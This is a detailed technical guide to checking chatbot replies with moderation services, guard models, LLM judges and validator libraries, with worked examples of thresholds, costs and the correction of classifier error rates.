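The tests are also old. OpenAI published the document on 2 June 2026 but ran the tests when it released the classifier, on 26 September 2024, and says they do not cover more recent datasets or models. Its current sample code uses the classifier to check GPT-6.2 Astra, which did not exist then. OpenAI compared the classifier with Perspective API, an older toxicity scorer, on public datasets, several of which consist of tweets, forum posts and comments. Insults in a chatbot's polished prose may be harder to detect than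 insults in angry forum posts.

OpenAI admits that the classifier may have "counterfactual bias", meaning that its score for a sentence may change when only the group named in the sentence changes. Training data often causes this. If a group's name appears mostly in abusive posts, a classifier can learn to treat the name itself as a sign of abuse.

To correct this, OpenAI wrote sentence templates such as "[subject] is selfish". Filling the gap with a demographic term such as "Latino" produced a hateful example, while a random object such as "black blanket" produced a safe one. The training data therefore also included harmless sentences containing the word "black". Adding 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data of an earlier version of the classifier raised its score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551.

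That is a large improvement in accuracy, but it does not measure bias. OpenAI says only that the examples reduced bias "to some degree". The published templates also contrast groups with objects and include no harmless sentences about groups, such as "My neighbour is Latino". A deployer whose users often discuss religion or ethnicity should test such sentences itself, because a higher rate of flags in those users' conversations may come from the classifier rather than the chatbot.

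### Probability and severity

Depending on the service, a score may estimate how likely content is to fall into a harmful category (probability) or how harmful it is (severity). Google's *Safety settings* illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". A filter might assign the first a higher probability of being unsafe, but most people would find the second more severe.

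Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* uses friendly insults as an example of content with high probability and low severity, and a medical or historical discussion that mentions violence as an example of content with low probability and high severity. A filter that acts only on probability may therefore block banter while letting through rarer, more severe content. Probability is the better guide to whether a reviewer would agree with a flag, but severity is more useful for deciding which flagged replies to read first.

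Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety covers four categories of harm (hate and fairness, sexual content, violence, and self-harm) and rates the severity of each text or image at one of four levels. In Microsoft's examples for text, "You are the bomb!" is safe, "I hate you! You are so stupid" is low-severity hate, a claim that old people should not be hired is medium, and a call to wipe out a group is high. The underlying API can return finer grades from 0 to 7, according to *Azure Content Safety*, a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation.

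A customer chooses the lowest severity level that the service should flag. If a company sets the hate filter to medium, a chatbot could call a courier stupid without being flagged, because Microsoft rates such an insult as low. Setting the filter to low would catch the insult, but Microsoft's low level also includes slurs quoted in research papers and content that defends an identity group. A company that wants to catch ordinary rudeness will have to accept some false alarms.

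### Google's safety settings and their defaults

Google offers its Gemini models through two main services, which filter content differently. In the Gemini Developer API, the settings act only on the probability that content is harmful. A developer can block content when that probability is high, at least medium, or anything above negligible. The adjustable categories are harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around the filters.

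The Google Cloud version returns both a probability score and a severity score, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. The deployer can choose to block replies based on the probability score alone, or when either score reaches the threshold.

Google's sample of a blocked reply shows the difference. Its probability of being hate speech is 0.11, which Google labels negligible, but its severity is 0.28, which counts as low. At the strictest threshold, the combined method would block the reply as hate speech, while the probability method would not. (In the sample, the reply is blocked anyway, because it has a 0.95 probability of being dangerous content.)

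Google's documentation is inconsistent about which method is the default. The guide says it is the combined method, but *SafetySetting*, an API reference that Google no longer updates, says it is probability. Google Cloud's web console uses only probability. A team that tests its settings in the console and then switches to the API may see different replies blocked, so it should set the method explicitly.

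The adjustable filters are all off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models because Google considers the models themselves safe enough for most uses. The guide's sample for direct web requests still marks "medium and above" as the default, so a developer who copies from it may think a filter is running when none is.

Developers cannot turn off some protections. The Developer API always blocks content that endangers children. On Google Cloud, fixed filters block child sexual abuse material and replies that reveal sensitive personal data, such as national identity numbers. Google also lists built-in protections to keep its models from helping with cyberattacks and dangerous weapons.

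Google Cloud returns no ratings when a filter is off, which is the default, so the deployer has nothing to chart. The "BLOCK_NONE" setting returns ratings without blocking anything, although Google restricts access to it for some model versions. With the strict settings, Google removes the text of blocked replies, so nobody can check afterwards whether the filter was right.

Safety filters can easily block replies by mistake or block too much. In one of Google's code samples, the developer sets every filter to its strictest level, tells the model to be as mean as possible and asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. The service blocks the reply as harassment, with a probability of 0.72. Google defines harassment as abuse of another individual, so a reply directed at the universe doesn't fit the definition.

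### Amazon Bedrock Guardrails

AWS's content filters cover hate, insults, sexual content, violence, misconduct (including crime and fraud) and prompt attacks. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* explains that a deployer can set different levels for prompts and responses and choose to block content or only detect it. Starting with detection alone is sensible because the team can see what a filter would have blocked before any customer is affected.

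Amazon Bedrock's content filters act on confidence, not severity, and the names of their settings can confuse people who have used Azure. According to AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a filter at "low" strength blocks only content that the classifier considers harmful with high confidence, so it is the most lenient setting apart from "none". In Azure, "low" is the strictest setting because it flags everything from low severity upwards. Microsoft's guide labels "low" the least restrictive setting, which contradicts its own description of what the setting does. A team moving from one service to the other should test the new settings on a few known bad replies rather than copy the old ones by name.

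In June 2026 AWS added an API that returns scores from 0 to 1 without requiring the deployer to set up a guardrail first. AWS's announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026), presents it as a tool for agents, which may take dozens of steps to answer one request. The deployer can run different checks at different steps, such as checking a web page the agent has just read for prompt attacks and the final reply for insults. The API never blocks anything itself, so the deployer writes code that uses the scores to block, retry, record or send the text to a reviewer.

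AWS calls the result for harmful content a "severity score", but it is unclear what the score measures. AWS's *GuardrailChecksContentFilterResultEntry* says higher values indicate greater severity, while its *Example configurations, results, and scores* says a higher score indicates a stronger match to the category, which sounds more like confidence. A team could investigate by scoring pairs of sentences like Google's two about robots. Until it has done so, it should not use the score to decide which incidents are most urgent.

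### Comparing the four services

| Service | Harm categories | What the score measures | Adjustable thresholds | Languages | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 13 | Confidence | Deployer can apply its own cut-offs to the scores | Better accuracy than the previous version across 40 languages | Free, with rate limits |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 4 | Severity | Off, low, medium or high | Trained and tested in 8 | 5,000 text records and 5,000 images a month free, then a charge per 1,000 |
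| Gemini safety settings | 4 main ones, plus others in some versions | Probability, and on Google Cloud also severity | Off, or three levels of blocking | Google refers to Gemini's general list | No separate charge in Google's safety guides |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 5, plus prompt attacks | Confidence; the newer API returns a "severity score" | None, low, medium or high; own cut-offs in the newer API | 3 in the Classic tier, about 80 in Standard | $0.15 per 1,000 text units from December 2024 |

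Moderation services with similar category names can cover different content. OpenAI would class instructions for shoplifting as illicit and AWS as misconduct, but none of Azure's four categories clearly covers them. Azure and OpenAI have separate categories for self-harm, Google includes it under dangerous content, and AWS does not mention it in its definitions. A company running a mental health chatbot should probably not rely on AWS's content filters alone.

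The language figures also need careful reading. Microsoft tested its models in English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese, and says they can work in many other languages, though with less certain accuracy. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* states that guardrails are ineffective in unsupported languages. Even in the Standard tier, AWS has tuned its content filters for only 17 languages and has only tested them in the rest. Zulu, Hausa and Amharic are missing from the list, so a chart showing no toxic replies in Zulu would be poor evidence that the chatbot produces none.

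AWS and Microsoft both charge by length, in units of up to 1,000 characters, and round up, so a reply of 1,001 characters costs twice as much as one of 1,000. At the dollar rate in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024), running the content filters on a million short replies a day costs $150 a day, and checking a million short prompts as well raises this to $300. Prices vary by region, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock pricing* lists about €0.26 per 1,000 units for the company's European Sovereign Cloud. Azure's free allowance covers about 167 short replies a day, which is enough for a trial but too few to find rare problems.

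Accuracy is harder to compare than price. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) says the service helps block "up to 88%" of harmful content in text and images. This figure is a maximum and is given without a false-alarm rate, so a buyer cannot compare it with OpenAI's results. Microsoft's and Google's guides to their filters explain the settings but give no error rates. A team choosing between services would learn more by running all of them on a few hundred of its own labelled replies.

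Unlike OpenAI and AWS, Google does not change the adjustable filters for a Gemini version after releasing it, so scores for one version should be comparable from month to month. But Google may change the filters between versions, so if scores shift after the deployer moves to a new one, the cause could be the model or the filter. Running replies from both versions through one independent classifier would help to separate the two effects.

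### What the harm categories leave out

A bad reply could score close to zero in every category above if it contains no abuse, sex, violence or instructions for a crime. For example, a bank's chatbot might politely tell a customer that a non-refundable fee is refundable, an airline's chatbot might recommend a competitor, or a careers chatbot might suggest lower salary targets to women than to men with the same experience.

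Some providers sell separate checks for the first two problems. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists word filters, which can block competitors' names, and denied topics, which a bank could use to stop its chatbot from giving illegal investment advice. These work for rules that a company can express as a word or a topic. A rule such as "offer a refund only if the order is over an hour late" depends on the facts of each order, so it needs a more flexible tool, such as a guard model that reads a written policy.

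To help catch false statements, AWS offers contextual grounding checks, which detect claims in a reply that the source material does not support. Microsoft has a similar feature, still in preview, which works only in English according to Microsoft's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*. Both are useful for chatbots that answer from help articles, but they test only whether a reply agrees with its source, so a chatbot that repeats an outdated refund policy would pass. AWS's Automated Reasoning checks instead test replies against a set of logical rules, which helps only if the rules are correct and cover the question.

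No comparable filter on these lists detects biased advice. Microsoft's category covers attacks and discriminatory language, despite having "fairness" in its name. It should catch a chatbot that writes that old people should not be hired, but it would miss one that gives older applicants slightly lower ratings with a polite explanation for each.

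## Checking outputs against your own policy: guard models, LLM judges and validators

If the standard harm categories don't cover a company's rule, the company has to write the rule down and find a tool that can apply it. LLM judges and guard models can both do this. Developers train guard models specifically to classify prompts or responses as acceptable or not, often against a written policy. Software libraries connect either kind of model to the chatbot and carry out the company's instructions for replies that fail.

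### A bank's rule on investment advice

Suppose a bank's chatbot may describe the bank's investment funds but must not give personal investment advice. The compliance team writes a short policy:

> 1. The model must not recommend that the customer buy, sell or keep an investment, or say that an investment suits them.
> 2. The model may explain how a product works, state its fees and risks, and offer an appointment with an adviser.
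> 3. A general statement about investing that the customer could take as a recommendation goes to a reviewer.

A customer tells a bank's chatbot that she is 58, has $40,000 in savings and is wondering whether to put it in the bank's Global Shares Fund. The chatbot could answer in at least three ways.

| Reply | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| "The fund holds shares in about 1,500 companies and charges 0.4% a year. Its value can fall. I can't tell you whether it suits you, but an adviser can." | Allowed |
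| "At 58 you have time to recover from a fall, so I'd put half of it in the fund." | Forbidden |
| "Many people in their late fifties move some of their money from shares into bonds." | Borderline, so a reviewer should read it |

A moderation endpoint would probably pass all three replies. A filter that blocked any talk of investments would stop the second reply, but it would also stop the first, which is the answer the bank wants. The third reply would be harmless if the customer had asked what other people do, but she asked what to do with her own savings.

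The bank could train its own classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that this usually means collecting thousands of labelled examples. The classifier has to infer the policy from the labels alone. If the compliance team later decided to allow replies like the third one, it would have to relabel the examples and train the classifier again. With a guard model that takes the policy as input, the team could edit one sentence of the policy instead.

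### How a guard model reaches a verdict

Llama Guard, which Meta released in December 2023, set the pattern for later guard models. Its prompt contains a list of harm categories followed by a conversation. The model writes "safe" or "unsafe", adding the category's code if the conversation is unsafe. Users could rewrite the list, but Meta had trained the model mainly on its own six categories, using 13,997 examples. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, counts no version of Llama Guard as supporting custom categories.

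OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, takes a policy and a piece of text. The bank would put its policy in the system message, and the customer's question and the chatbot's reply in the user message. The model first writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict in whatever format the bank has specified. For the second reply, the output might be "violation", the number of the broken rule and a one-sentence explanation.

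OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends four parts for a policy: instructions, definitions, criteria and examples close to the boundary. The bank's three rules cover only the criteria. The bank would still need to define "investment", including whether a savings account counts, and could use the three replies as examples. The guide advises against words such as "generally" and "usually", and suggests a length of 400 to 600 tokens, although the model can handle about 10,000. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-written policies that deployers can start from for products with teenage users.

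Shieldstral, a smaller guard from the French company Mistral, works faster because it doesn't write out any reasoning. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a model that answers one yes-or-no question about one piece of content. The bank might ask, "Does this reply recommend an investment to the customer or tell them that one suits them?" The model calculates a number for each possible answer, z_yes and z_no, and converts the two into a score s between 0 and 1:

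s = e^z_yes / (e^z_yes + e^z_no)

If the forbidden reply produced z_yes = 3 and z_no = 0, its score would be 0.95. If the borderline reply produced z_yes = 1.2 and z_no = 2.0, its score would be 0.31, and it would pass at the default threshold of 0.5. The bank could send replies with middling scores to a reviewer or, better, check them with a second question written for rule 3, since a middling score may only reflect uncertainty about rule 1.

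Mistral trained Shieldstral on the same text paired with different questions, so that the model's answers would depend on the question as well as the text. For example, a message encouraging someone to burn down a house appeared with a question about violence, where the correct answer was yes, and with a question about a related but different harm, where it was no. A model that only recognised unpleasant text would get the second question wrong.

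### Current open-weight guards

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, so a bank can check replies without sending customers' conversations to another company. Ponak writes in *Welcoming Mistral's Shieldstral to the ROOST Model Community* that most of the open-weight safety models released in 2026 accept custom policies. ROOST is a non-profit that supports open safety tools, including several of these models.

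The table gives F1 scores from Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0*. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either is low. The test set, ToxicChat, consists of messages people sent to a chatbot.

| Guard model | Released | Parameters | Custom policy? | Output | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 2025 | 12 billion | No | Label | 51.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | September 2025 | 0.6, 4 or 8 billion | No | Label with a risk level | 75.6% (8 billion) |
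| gpt-oss-safeguard | October 2025 | 20 or 120 billion | Yes | Reasoning, then a label | 79.8% (20 billion) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 2026 | 4 billion | Yes | Label, with reasoning for custom rules | 72.2% |
| Shieldstral | August 2026 | 3 billion | Yes | Score | 84.1% |

Mistral ran these tests and its own model came first, but the score it reports for gpt-oss-safeguard is almost identical to the 79.9% in OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025). The ranking also depends on the test. On another set of prompts, WildGuardTest, Qwen3Guard (88.2%), Shieldstral (88.1%) and gpt-oss-safeguard (87.3%) practically tied. Neither test contains anything like the bank's rule.

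Mistral also built a test of 52 narrower categories, with names and boundaries that differed from those in Shieldstral's training data. On this test, gpt-oss-safeguard scored higher than Shieldstral, with an F1 of 94.1% against 91.3%. Calvi and colleagues attribute this to its larger size, its reasoning and the detailed policy it received for each category.

Qwen3Guard can't take the bank's policy as input, but Alibaba's Qwen team designed it to check text while a chatbot is still writing, which suits products that stream their answers (Qwen, 2025).

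Two newer models try to combine custom rules with the speed of a simple classifier. Musubi's PolicyLM, with 1.7 billion parameters, reads a policy and scores several categories in one pass. *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models* (Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak, 2026) calls it a "decision model" because it scores a fixed set of answers and writes no text. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) describes a similar model and says that, for a given prompt length, the computation needed stays roughly constant when it is asked many policy questions at once. This would help a bank with thirty rules, since Shieldstral needs a separate call for each. Both descriptions come from organisations promoting the models, so a buyer should test the models first.

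### LLM judges and agreement with people

An LLM judge needs the same information as a guard model, but the developer has to supply all of it in the prompt because nobody has trained the judge for the task. The prompt usually contains a rubric (the criteria for grading), some graded examples and an output format. For the bank, the rubric might cover whether the reply names an investment, whether it refers to the customer's circumstances, and whether it states or implies that she should act. The judge would return a verdict ("allowed", "forbidden" or "review"), the number of the rule, and the words in the reply that determined the verdict.

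Asking a model for the words that decided its verdict makes the verdict quicker to check. OpenAI's user guide suggests that asking gpt-oss-safeguard for a short explanation also makes it reason more carefully. However, the technical report warns that the model's reasoning can include invented content that doesn't reflect the policy it was given, so a persuasive explanation is weak evidence that the verdict is correct.

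Comparing the judge's labels with people's gives better evidence. Suppose compliance staff label 200 replies and find 20 that contain personal advice. The judge flags 18, including 12 of those 20. It agrees with the staff on those 12 and on 174 acceptable replies, or 93% of the total. But a judge that approved everything would agree with them 90% of the time, because 180 of the 200 replies are acceptable.

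Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. Staff flag 10% of replies and the judge flags 9%, so by chance they would both flag 0.10 × 0.09 = 0.9% and both approve 0.90 × 0.91 = 81.9%, agreeing on 82.8% in total.

κ = (0.93 − 0.828) / (1 − 0.828) ≈ 0.59

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.59 is mediocre. The judge missed 8 of the 20 pieces of advice, a recall of 60%. Two members of staff should also label the same replies independently. If they disagree often, the policy is probably unclear, and a better judge won't fix that.

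Language can change a judge's verdict. In tests at Mozilla.ai on answers to refugees and asylum seekers, guardrails gave different scores when the same policy was written in English and in Farsi (Pakzad, 2026, *From Evaluation to Guardrails*). A bank that serves customers in Spanish should therefore check its judge against Spanish labels too.

A judge also can't verify facts that are missing from its prompt. Pakzad found that text-only guardrails often approved replies they couldn't check, such as referrals to organisations that might not exist. The bank's judge would approve the first reply even if the fund charged 0.9% a year, unless its prompt included the current list of fees.

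Giving a judge a search tool often makes little difference to its verdict. Thirty-five people at a conference compared judges with and without tools on the same replies, and 90% of the verdicts agreed. In one case, a search exposed a factual error and the verdict dropped from pass to borderline. Some judges hardly used the tools. GPT-5 Nano averaged 0.2 tool calls per run, compared with 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The participants chose their own scenarios, so the 90% figure is only a rough guide.

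### Tests on unfamiliar policies

A guard model can score well on a safety benchmark without closely following the policy it is given, because its built-in definition of harm may match the benchmark's. Ponak points out that such a model will fail when a company's rules differ from that definition.

*LPG* (2026) tests this by taking conversations that broke a rule, deleting only that rule from the policy and running the guard again. The conversations no longer broke any rule, so the correct verdict was "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, gave that verdict in 64% of cases, and its reasoning version did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, which was specially trained to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%. The bank could run the same test by deleting rule 1 and checking whether the second reply still fails. If it does, the guard is probably relying on what it learned about financial advice in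 training.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison. Researchers from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne tested ten leading general models and five guard models on 1,000 conversations in areas such as privacy, fraud and specialised advice. The simplest policies had about 16 independent rules, and a conversation broke five or six of them. A model's answer counted as an exact match only if it listed every broken rule and no others. AI models wrote the conversations and policies and decided the labels by majority vote. Human experts agreed with over 90% of the labels they reviewed.

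| Model | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy at once | 54.0% | 35.3% |
| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy at once | 38.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% |
| DynaGuard-8B, one rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% |

These scores make the models look less accurate than they are, because one misjudged rule makes the whole case count as wrong. If a model judges each of 16 rules correctly 96% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all of them right in only about 0.96^16 = 52% of cases. GPT-5.5's result on independent rules is therefore consistent with roughly 96% accuracy per rule. The policies with exceptions had about 29 rules, and at the same accuracy a model would get all of them right in about a third of cases, close to the actual 35.3%.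 The longer list may therefore explain most of GPT-5.5's decline.

The same calculation for gpt-oss-safeguard-120b gives about 94% per rule without exceptions and 87% with them, so the exceptions probably did make it less accurate. Its score recovered to 42.3% when the researchers gave it one rule at a time, together with the relevant exceptions. A bank using this model should also give it one rule at a time, even though this takes more calls. OpenAI also reports in its user guide that adding more policies to one prompt slightly lowers accuracy.

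Many errors on the simple policies came from matching words without checking their meaning. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a statement as the chatbot's own when the chatbot had denied it or attributed it to someone else. Such a judge might flag "I can't tell you to put half your savings in the fund" as advice. When a policy included exceptions, models often relied on one phrase that resembled the exception and overlooked the context that ruled it out.

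A guard model's results on one dataset may not carry over to another. *AdaGuard* (2026) reports that a guard with 4 billion parameters judged 89% of cases correctly on one set of custom policies and 72% on another. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that guards did worse on new prompts than on public benchmarks, possibly because they had seen similar benchmark data in training. Some models were also very sensitive to the wording of their instructions. ShieldGemma-2B's accuracy varied by 20.7 percentage points across seven prompt templates, while Qwen3Guard-8B's varied by one point.

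Guards also reject safe requests. *Safe responses matter* (2026) compared guards for models that handle images and text, and found one that rejected every safe request along with the harmful ones. Most of the others missed little harmful content but rejected many safe requests. The paper's own guard, OutGuard, uses both the request and the response. It kept both kinds of error below 10% on familiar data but rejected more safe requests on unfamiliar data.

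An experiment by Calvi and colleagues shows that training choices can cause over-blocking. An early version of Shieldstral, trained only on public datasets, caught 46% of violations in a set of unfamiliar categories (its recall), and 91% of its flags were correct (its precision). Adding synthetic examples raised recall to 95% but lowered precision to 76%. Mistral then blended several versions of the model, which gave 86% recall and 92% precision. Precision would be lower in a bank's traffic, where violations are rarer than in this test.

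### Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails

Guardrails AI, an open-source Python library, uses components called validators to check a model's replies and act on the results. Each validator checks one property of a reply, such as whether it contains a card number, and returns a pass or a fail. It may use a pattern search, a small classifier or an LLM. The developer combines validators into a "guard" and chooses what action each one takes if a reply fails its check.

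| Action | Name in the library | What happens | Possible use at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | `exception` | The library raises an error, and the bank's code sends a preset message | Abusive language |
| Fix | `fix` | The validator substitutes a corrected version | Masking a card number |
| Retry | `reask` | The library tells the model what was wrong and asks for a new reply | Personal investment advice (rule 1) |
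| Log only | `noop` | The reply goes out unchanged, and the library records the failure | General statements about investing (rule 3) |

Two more actions are `filter`, which removes the failing part of a structured output, and `refrain`, which returns nothing. "Fix" works only if the validator can produce a correction. A validator can easily mask digits, but turning "I'd put half of it in the fund" into an acceptable answer takes another model call, so a retry suits rule 1 better. The developer limits the number of retries and decides what the customer sees if the last one also fails.

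Retries, like blocking, can hide a worsening model from anyone who looks only at the final replies, so the bank should chart first-draft failures separately. It makes sense to start a new validator on "log only", as with AWS's filters.

NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, also open-source, covers more of the conversation. It can place checks, called rails, on the user's message, the course of the dialogue, the retrieved documents, the tool calls and the final reply. Developers can describe permitted dialogues in a small language, Colang. For example, the bank could make the system recognise "Should I invest?" and offer an appointment before the model writes anything. One output rail uses an LLM to check the reply against a written policy and determine whether to block it, much like an LLM judge. NeMo Guardrails suits a company that wants to control the whole dialogue, while Guardrails AI is simpler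 for checking a finished reply or a form that a model has filled in. With either library, accuracy depends mostly on the models and rules the developer supplies.

### Delay, cost and accuracy

A guard that writes out its reasoning takes longer than one that returns a single score. Ponak and colleagues say models that generate text take seconds per check, which is too slow for live chat. Mistral says Shieldstral runs on one graphics card with 16 GB of memory, and according to TechInformed the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard also fits on one. Much of the difference in speed therefore comes from how much text each model writes rather than from its size.

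Cheaper models can be nearly as accurate as the most expensive one. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro came within about two points of GPT-5.5 on a measure that gives partial credit, at a much lower cost. OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat gpt-oss-safeguard. A bank that has collected enough reviewed replies may therefore do better with its own small classifier, at least for rules that seldom change.

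Most large services combine light checks with ones that need more computing power. For topics such as self-harm, OpenAI first runs a small, fast classifier to pick out relevant content, which a slower reasoning model then checks against the policy. Even so, safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing power in some of its recent launches. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a slightly different system, which sends only the hard cases to the larger of two guard models.

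Suppose the bank sends 100,000 replies a day. A fast guard costs $0.05 per 1,000 replies and an LLM judge costs $5. The judge catches 95% of the bad replies it checks, whether or not they are hard for the guard to classify.

| Arrangement | Replies the judge reads | Daily cost | Share of bad replies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge reads everything | 100,000 | $500 | 95% |
| Guard flags 2% and catches 90% of bad replies | 2,000, plus 1,000 at random | $20 | About 86% |
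| Guard flags 10% and catches 98% of bad replies | 10,000, plus 1,000 at random | $60 | About 93% |

The last column multiplies the two recall figures (0.90 × 0.95 and 0.98 × 0.95) and ignores the few bad replies that turn up in the random sample. The judge can dismiss the guard's false alarms but can't recover what the guard missed, so the guard should err on the side of flagging too much. The random sample comes from replies the guard approved, and it gives the bank its only regular estimate of how much the guard misses.

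In the third arrangement, nine in ten customers wait only for the guard. The rest also wait for the judge, unless the bank sends the chatbot's replies to them first and checks afterwards. Checking afterwards may be acceptable for borderline statements under rule 3, which a reviewer will read anyway. For rule 1 the delay is probably worthwhile, because a customer who reads "I'd put half of it in the fund" may act on it before anyone can correct it.

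## Setting thresholds and checking the classifier's own errors

Every tool that scores outputs makes mistakes, so a team needs to know its classifier's error rates before drawing strong conclusions from a chart of flagged outputs.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a chatbot sends 1,000,000 replies in a month, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier flags 90% of the harmful replies (its recall). It passes 99% of the harmless ones (its specificity) and wrongly flags the other 1% (its false-positive rate).

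| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flagged replies are harmful, a precision of about 8%, so reviewers would read about twelve flagged replies for every harmful one. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 9%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

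A balanced test set can hide this problem. On 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless examples, the same classifier would flag 900 of the harmful ones and 10 of the harmless ones, a precision of 99%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure to a customer who would then see a precision of 8% in use.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam et al., 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to posts breaking a given policy. An LLM labels a daily sample of posts, and engineers tune its prompt mainly to reduce false positives while keeping recall above a minimum. Because violations are rare, labelling errors tend to push the measured rate up. Pinterest therefore treats a sudden rise as suspect until the LLM has relabelled the same posts and experts have checked the most influential ones. The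 experts usually find that the false positives are borderline posts, so a false alarm can still be informative.

### Estimating the true rate from the flagged rate

In the example, the classifier flags 1.089% of replies, almost eleven times the true rate of 0.1%. A team that knows the classifier's error rates can correct for this. The flagged replies consist of the harmful ones it catches and the harmless ones it flags by mistake:

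flagged rate = recall × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

= (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.001

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for LLM judges. When harms are rare, the formula's result depends heavily on an accurate figure for specificity. The table shows what the team would conclude from the same 10,890 flags if its measured error rates were slightly off.

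| Assumed recall | Assumed specificity | Estimated harmful replies per million |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (correct) | 99.0% (correct) | 1,000 |
| 80% | 99.0% | 1,127 |
| 90% | 99.1% | 2,121 |
| 90% | 98.9% | −124 |

An error of 10 percentage points in recall changes the estimate by 13%, while an error of only 0.1 percentage points in specificity either doubles it or makes it impossibly negative.

Few teams can measure specificity that precisely. If staff labelled 1,000 harmless replies and found that the classifier had flagged ten, the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate would be 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected estimate could then range from zero to about 6,100 harmful replies. Even 38,000 labelled replies would only narrow that range to between zero and about 2,100.

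Labeling a random sample of the flagged replies usually costs less. Reviewers would find about 83 harmful replies in a sample of 1,000, which implies that the classifier caught between 735 and 1,108 in total. Dividing by the recall of 90% gives an estimate of roughly 820 to 1,230 harmful replies, including those the classifier missed. The team still needs a figure for recall, but an error in that figure changes the estimate only proportionally.

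The formula works much better for common problems. If 10% of replies were incomplete, and a judge detected them with the same error rates, a mistake of 0.1 percentage points in specificity would move the estimate only from 10% to 9.9% or 10.1%. Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate and applies the formula once the false-positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured rate. The false-positive rate in the chatbot example is well above that limit, but the correction is also unstable there, so the team would do better to reduce false positives first.

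A weak classifier makes the estimate unstable because the formula divides by recall + specificity − 1, which is then small (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, 2026). *Catching One in Five* (2026) gives a rough illustration from a judge that caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns in agents that handle transactions. If such a judge flagged 10% of cases as defective, the true rate could be between 29% and 56%, depending on its exact error rates. If it flagged none, no formula could recover the true rate.

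### Choosing a threshold

To choose a threshold, a team needs a labelled sample that includes unflagged replies. Labels on flagged replies alone can be used to estimate precision, but not how many harmful replies the classifier missed. A random sample of 2,000 would contain only about two harmful replies at the rate above, so it makes sense to draw some replies from each band of scores and weight the results to account for each reply's chance of selection.

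The team can then calculate precision and recall at each possible threshold and plot them against each other. The resulting precision-recall curve shows how much precision the team loses for each gain in recall. The best point on the curve depends on what each kind of error costs. Suppose reviewing a flagged reply costs $0.50, and the team considers two possible costs for a missed harmful reply.

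| Threshold | Harmful replies flagged | Harmless replies flagged | Precision | Total cost if a miss costs $20 | Total cost if a miss costs $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 950 | 30,000 | 3% | $16,475 | $20,475 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | $7,445 | **$15,445** |
| 0.7 | 750 | 2,000 | 27% | **$6,375** | $26,375 |
| 0.9 | 500 | 300 | 63% | $10,400 | $50,400 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 costs about $27 in reviewers' time for each extra harmful reply caught, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 costs about $200. A manager can usually say whether preventing a harmful reply is worth $27 or $200, even though nobody can price one exactly.

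If a flag blocks a reply instead of sending it to a reviewer, each false alarm keeps a good answer from a customer. The same classifier can therefore use two thresholds, such as 0.5 for review and 0.9 for blocking.

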